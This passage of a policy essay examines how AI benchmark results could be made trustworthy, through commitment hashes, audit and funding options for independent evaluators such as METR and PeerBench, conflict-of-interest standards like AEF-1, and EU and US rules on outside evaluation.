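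A sponsor could no longer change the questions after seeing the results. If a company released different weights from those it had tested, anyone who could download them would notice that the hash didn't match the registered one. But a company could still test 27 variants elsewhere and register only the best. A hash also doesn't show whether the questions were fair. Labs that keep their weights secret would presumably have to put them on strangers' computers, so few of the leading labs are likely to join.

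The grading also looks less reliable than Huang and colleagues suggest. In their example, five human auditors grade an item and at least four must be right. Honest auditors are wrong 30% of the time, and 10% of auditors are malicious. Huang and colleagues give the chance of a correct result as 84.7%, but their formula gives 39%.

A vendor could use commitments without a blockchain or outside computers. For example, Cursor could have published a hash of the CursorBench tasks and scoring rules before testing Composer 2.5. It could also have used a Merkle tree, which hashes each task and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. With 1,024 tasks, Cursor could later reveal any single task and prove it belonged to the original set by supplying ten other hashes.

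An outside auditor could then choose 30 tasks at random and ask to see them. If a tenth of the tasks were unfair, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one. Cursor's customers would have to accept that the auditor might see some of their code, but most of it would stay private.

### Costs and objections

| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves | Main cost | Who uses it |
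|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to publish tests | Legal bans on outside results | Too little money for testing | Unwelcome publicity | Databricks, PlanetScale |
| Audit before publication | Breaches of the test's rules | Tests that are too narrow | Auditors and slower publication | TPC |
| Review by competitors | Faults that rivals can find in the code | Withdrawals before publication | Several weeks of engineers' time | MLPerf |
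| No retraction | Hidden low scores | Selection before submission | Early exposure of unreleased models | Arena, only for public models |
| Cap on private variants | Much of the luck in choosing a winner | Repeated rounds, unless the cap covers the total | Slower product research | Not Arena |
| Sampling by uncertainty | Extra votes for established models | Extra votes for companies with many new variants | Visitors see weaker models more often | Arena's team proposed it |
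| Audit trail | Undisclosed faults in the tasks | Incomplete or false accounts | Careful review of every task | OpenAI in 2024, in part |
| Private questions, public design | Much of the training on test questions | Questions that suit the operator | A steady supply of new questions | The SAT, NIST |
| Commitment before scoring | Later changes to the test or model | Unfair choices made beforehand | Little for a hash, much more for TRUST | Proposal only |

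Labs could object that limits on private testing would slow their work. Singh and colleagues accept that there are valid reasons for such tests. If a round of voting took a week, testing 27 variants three at a time would take about two months. But a lab could shorten the delay by comparing most of the variants with its own testers first.

A ban on retractions might be harder for labs to accept, because it could reveal products they hadn't announced. Arena could wait until a lab released a model, then publish the number of variants and all their scores without describing the variants. This is close to the footnote Willison suggested, and it would give readers most of what they need. Arena would also need a deadline for publishing the scores of variants that never led to a release.

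A more serious objection is that disclosure may reassure readers without changing what companies do. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic kept publishing their coding scores despite their own footnotes about memorisation. He doesn't test how readers respond, but a buyer could easily assume from such a footnote that the lab has dealt with the problem.

The TPC's history supports this objection. The TPC required full disclosure from the start, yet Oracle withdrew its disputed results only after the council had banned benchmark specials. A vendor-run leaderboard would need a comparable penalty, such as removing a result until the company corrects it. The operator would have to impose that penalty on its customers and sometimes on itself.

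## Who could run evaluations independently, and who would pay?

An evaluator that sells nothing to the labs could publish an unwelcome score without losing a customer, but few organisations are in that position. A university group or a non-profit can afford to test models that anyone can use, but only a lab can disclose what it did before release, such as how many variants it tried and which results it left unpublished. Evaluators who want this information depend on the labs for it, even if they refuse the labs' money.

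### The candidates

| Candidate | Money | Access to models | Staff | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University projects | Mostly grants | Public versions | Academics and students | None |
| Epoch AI | Grants, and OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath | Mostly public versions | Its own researchers | None |
| METR | Donations, plus free tokens from labs | Inside a lab, by invitation | About 2.5 full-time people on its largest recent assessment | None |
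| UK and US government institutes | Taxes | By agreement with labs | Their own researchers and outside partners | Labs have taken part voluntarily |
| European Commission | Taxes | It can demand access | Its AI Office and appointed experts | The EU's AI Act |
| Accenture | Anthropic's fees and its own investment | Similar to an employee's | Its AI business, Faculty | Only its contract |

University projects need the least permission. A research grant could cover the roughly $40,000 that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent on one round of tests. Keeping a ranking up to date is harder. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that LiveBench, which gets new questions every month, depends on one research team's willingness to maintain it. Outside testers may also face legal threats from the companies they test. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through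 Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop on the need for legal protections, or "safe harbors", for such testers.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies what AI systems can do and what risks they create. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments. It accepts free tokens from labs, which METR says it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This makes METR less dependent on labs than fees would, but if a lab stopped supplying tokens, METR would have to buy them itself.

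Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Both countries belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which has written guidance for third-party evaluators. The AI Security Institute (2026) describes this as the network's first such document. The guidance should make outside tests more consistent, but it doesn't give evaluators access to models.

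Publicly funded testing can have conflicts of interest too. Scale AI announced a partnership with the US AI Safety Institute to develop tests together, which labs could choose to take with Scale. Scale also sells data to labs, so the government took on a conflict of interest by partnering with it.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants auditors to see much more than they do now. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that former OpenAI employees founded AVERI to set standards for audits, and that auditors can usually use only a model's public interface. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, and colleagues at 27 other institutions have proposed eight principles for audits, including independence, rigour and continuous monitoring. They also define four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit at the lowest to continuous checking at the highest, which should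 work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. According to the security site RockCyber, they recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the top two infeasible for now.

AVERI's proposals are about safety and security claims, but an auditor with the access AVERI proposes could also count the variants a lab had tested on Arena, ask whether it had shelved an unflattering benchmark, and confirm that a published score came from the released model. Outsiders have so far had to estimate these things or take the lab's word for them.

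Commercial firms are starting to get such access. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture evaluators would work inside the company, testing models and safeguards with access comparable to an employee's. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. This gives Accenture good reason to want safe, capable models. But it also earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, so a damaging report about Claude could cost it sales.

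### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, which Bak-Coleman criticises. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce, a non-profit, founded and chairs the Forum, which published the standard on 4 December 2025. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in.

Bak-Coleman quotes AEF-1's main rules on independence. They forbid the tested company from having "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", but handle many other ties through disclosure. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any equity stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator, and state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the tested company or a direct competitor.

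The AI Evaluator Forum went further in an open letter on the day of Anthropic's announcement, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its more than 100 signatories say that embedded evaluators should not accept any payment that depends on their findings, and that labs should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them. The condition on other business would rule out Accenture, and it would keep Scale from working inside a lab that buys its data. Arena is a harder case because the service it sells to labs is evaluation.

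The letter also asks for access equal to that of a lab's highly privileged employees, protection from retaliation, and a time limit on redactions. The chief executives of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, which both publish model rankings, signed it in a personal capacity.

The Forum's members also have an interest in these rules, because they are evaluators and a ban on firms with commercial ties would remove some of their competition. METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to AEF-1, the standard METR now applies to its own work. Evaluators are obvious candidates to write such a standard, but they may be slow to notice the conflicts that are common in their field.

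### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is a good test of AEF-1, because METR took no fee and had unusually deep access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

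METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have been surprising. METR relied on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, the growth rate had risen 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Even evaluators inside a lab can struggle to distinguish real progress from tuning to benchmarks.

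Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

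One of the evaluators was also discussing a job with Anthropic. METR correctly answered "No" to the AEF-1 checklist's question about simultaneous employment, because talks are not employment. METR still disclosed the talks, and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) cites that disclosure. The paper also quotes METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which has a broader test than the checklist. Staff must write down the details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

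Many reasonable outsiders would at least slightly doubt the independence of a METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a prospective employee might hope to receive some. How much this matters depends on what the evaluator did. A full-time member of a team equivalent to 2.5 full-time people would have done 40% of the work. METR could have moved the evaluator to another project when the talks began, and AEF-1 would be stronger if it required that.

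It is unclear which direction a bias would take. Anthropic would have welcomed a report of low risk, but it might also have welcomed a report of rapid progress just before it sold shares, even though its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

METR's record suggests that it does not simply tell Anthropic what it wants to hear. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, criticising the size and wording of a staff survey used as evidence. Anthropic still gave METR access three months later. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR kept its access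 after one critical review, but this does not show whether it softened other findings.

### The other gaps

Bak-Coleman's most convincing complaint is that AEF-1's employment question covers only the present. Someone who left a lab last month can evaluate it this month and truthfully answer "No". The journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He gives two examples. A researcher who had advised OpenAI and contributed to its safety report on GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that included GPT-4o. Another left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, and METR's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. Neither example is evidence of a biased result, and former employees often understand a lab's systems best, but adding a look-back period to the question would take almost no effort.

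He also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. OpenAI could in principle control a firm that tests Anthropic's models, provided the firm disclosed any stake OpenAI held in it. The heart associations that write US treatment guidelines are stricter. They let an expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

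Bak-Coleman's real-world example is weaker. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as an embedded assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it is unclear from the announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and an early investor often has little. Still, a leaderboard operator in that position would be ranking its investor's main rival, so a ban on control by competitors would be a sensible addition.

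A standard can do less about an evaluator's hope of being invited back. The Forum's letter asks for protection against retaliation, but a lab doesn't have to give a reason for choosing someone else. Fixed terms would help. If a lab had to admit the same evaluator for three years, the evaluator could publish criticism in the first two without worrying about the next invitation.

The last gap, according to Bak-Coleman, is that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his first post, on 28 November, he mapped the ties among the Forum's twelve members, AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk. He argues that wealthy investors in AI fund charities, which fund evaluators, while staff move among all three. He suggests that few people would call oil inspectors independent if they had the same ties to oil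 companies.

The map shows connections but not whether they affected any scores. To change a score, a donor's stake would have to influence the donor, then the charity, then the evaluator, and the pressure can weaken at each step. Many of these donors also give because they fear AI, which might make the evaluators they support too alarmed rather than too lenient. Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and answers that his concern is the structure and public trust, not individuals' motives. His case for disclosure is strong even if no donor has ever influenced a result.

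After the first post, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1, and he responded to it in a second post on 3 December.

### PeerBench

Wohnig and colleagues propose replacing the single trusted evaluator with a community. They compare AI testing to a supervised exam with secret questions, and have built a prototype, PeerBench, that works in six steps.

1. A contributor writes a private test and the software to score it, and the system records a hash of both.
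2. The contributor runs the test on every registered model, keeps the answers and calculates the scores.
3. A central server assigns at least three reviewers at random. They see small portions of the test as images and rate its quality from −1 to 2.
4. The server converts the ratings and the contributor's reputation into a weight for the test.
5. The test joins a pool of live tests. To make room, the server retires a test with zero weight or, if there is none, the oldest one. It then publishes the retired test with all the answers, scores and reviews.
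6. The server updates everyone's reputation. In the full design, it also takes deposits from people who submit malicious tests or consistently disagree with the consensus.

A model's score is the weighted average of its results. If q is the average quality rating and r is the contributor's reputation, the weight of a test is

w = max(0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, r/100))

A test rated 1 from a newcomer with no reputation gets a weight of 0.7. A test rated 0 from a contributor with a reputation of 200 gets 0.6, and even one rated −0.8 gets a small positive weight. Reputation is the sum of past quality ratings plus bonuses for credentials, so 200 tests rated 1 are enough to reach the maximum. The formula therefore lets prolific contributors keep weak tests in the ranking, though Wohnig and colleagues present it only as one possible version.

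The review system also rewards agreement. A reviewer's reputation is the correlation between their ratings and the final consensus, and reviewers can see earlier ratings, so they can easily look accurate by copying them. If two reviewers with a stake in a test rate it 2, an honest one rates it −1, and all three have equal reputations, the test gets an average of 1 and the honest reviewer's reputation is likely to fall.

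As in TRUST, the hash doesn't stop a contributor from choosing unfair questions. Suppose models A and B each solve half of a large set of questions, independently of each other. A contributor could test B on all the questions and submit only those it fails. B would then score zero and A about 50%. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam for a milder version of this, because its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. Wohnig and colleagues expect comparisons between contributors to expose such tricks, which is plausible for a gap of 50 points but not for one of three.

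The fairest method would be to finish the questions before a model's release, test every model on them at once, and then discard the questions. PeerBench could do this in scheduled rounds, but labs would have to wait for the next round and contributors would constantly have to write new tests. The prototype therefore prioritizes scoring new models immediately. A new model's maker may already have seen the live questions when one of its earlier models took the same tests, so the new model's first score is preliminary until PeerBench retires those tests.

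The labs also run their own models in the prototype and receive the questions through their own servers, so a lab could answer with a special version that customers can't use, much as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. Wohnig and colleagues want a sealed testing environment in which every model runs under the same conditions, and suggest packaging models so that labs can protect their weights. Until labs accept something like that, PeerBench would be better at checking test writers than labs.

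Someone would still have to run the server and pay for it. They suggest NIST, MLCommons or a new foundation as the host, with public money and modest submission fees. They also consider charging model makers for the service and rewarding contributors with the revenue, but this would bring back some of the pressure Arena faces.

### Who could pay

| Source of money | Main pressure on the evaluator | Example |
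|---|---|---|
| Fees from the tested company | To keep the client | Accenture at Anthropic |
| A pooled industry fund | To avoid tests that all the labs dislike | A proposed AI Assessment Fund |
| Philanthropy | To share the donors' priorities | METR |
| Buyers' subscriptions | To keep useful results private | Artificial Analysis, in part |
| Taxes | To suit the government of the day | The UK's AI Security Institute |

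Fees can raise the most money quickly. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, or an average of at least $200 million a year. Anthropic's share for one year would pay for 5,000 rounds of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tests. Embedded evaluation is a much larger job than running benchmarks, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the sum is excessive. But it suggests that a lack of money in the industry isn't what prevents independent rankings. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its evaluator directly, but that neither exists yet.

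A pooled fund would make an evaluator less dependent on any one lab. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for leading AI companies to finance a common AI Assessment Fund. If five labs paid equal shares, a lab that disliked a result could withdraw only a fifth of the money, while an evaluator with a single client could lose all its funding. A compulsory levy would prevent labs from withdrawing at all. But under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, would convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. Labs that compete over rankings may still agree that they don't want anyone to count their private variants.

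The fund would therefore need someone else to choose the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. The Federation complains that AI safety claims still rely on companies' own tests or on evaluators the companies have picked. A clearinghouse could assign evaluators to labs in rotation, so no evaluator would depend on the company it had just tested for its next job.

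Philanthropy has paid for much of the independent work so far, but Tech Policy Press calls it unpredictable and insufficient. Grants also can't buy evaluators access. In a call for research proposals, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) noted that third-party evaluators already faced significant limits on what they could examine. Donors tend to fund research on questions that interest them, and many who fund AI evaluation care more about catastrophic risk than about which coding agent a business should buy.

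Subscriptions from business customers create the least pressure to flatter the labs, but a published ranking also helps people who didn't pay for it. Suppose a $40,000 test would save each of 1,000 companies $1,000. No single company would pay for the test, even though together they would save $1 million. An evaluator can solve this by selling its best results privately, as many market research firms do, but then smaller buyers have to rely on the labs' announcements.

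Tax funding avoids that problem because a government can pay for a test and let everyone use the result. But a government may want its own country's labs to look good, or may cut the budget of an institute that embarrasses them. For rankings of released models, public grants to several universities are probably the safest choice. These tests are cheap to run, anyone can repeat them, and no single funder or lab could easily silence all the groups.

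### What the law requires

The EU has the strongest legal power over outside evaluation. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a company that refuses access. The Act refers to access through programming interfaces and other technical means, including source code. Draft rules for using this power gave a more detailed list, which included model weights, the computers that host them, and every level of access that a company gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed this list in its comments on the draft.

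An evaluator with those powers would not need an invitation, so it would not face the pressure Bak-Coleman describes. But the Commission can use them only to check compliance with the Act or investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. It has no duty to check whether one model beats another on a coding test.

The EU's Code of Practice for these models goes further on outside evaluators. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, and signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. There are exceptions, for example if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company looks for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the Commission held on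 who should count as qualified and independent. The Code, too, covers systemic risk, not leaderboards.

The US relies more on voluntary arrangements. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate". Legislators favour other approaches, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* surveys state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry plans. The organisation's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

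That danger would be greater if a lab could advertise a safety audit as proof of its benchmark scores. An auditor might confirm that a model can't help build a weapon without asking how many times the lab ran a coding test before publishing the best result. Rules for risk audits could require the auditor to check the capability scores in the lab's launch post as well, at little extra cost because the auditor is already inside the company.
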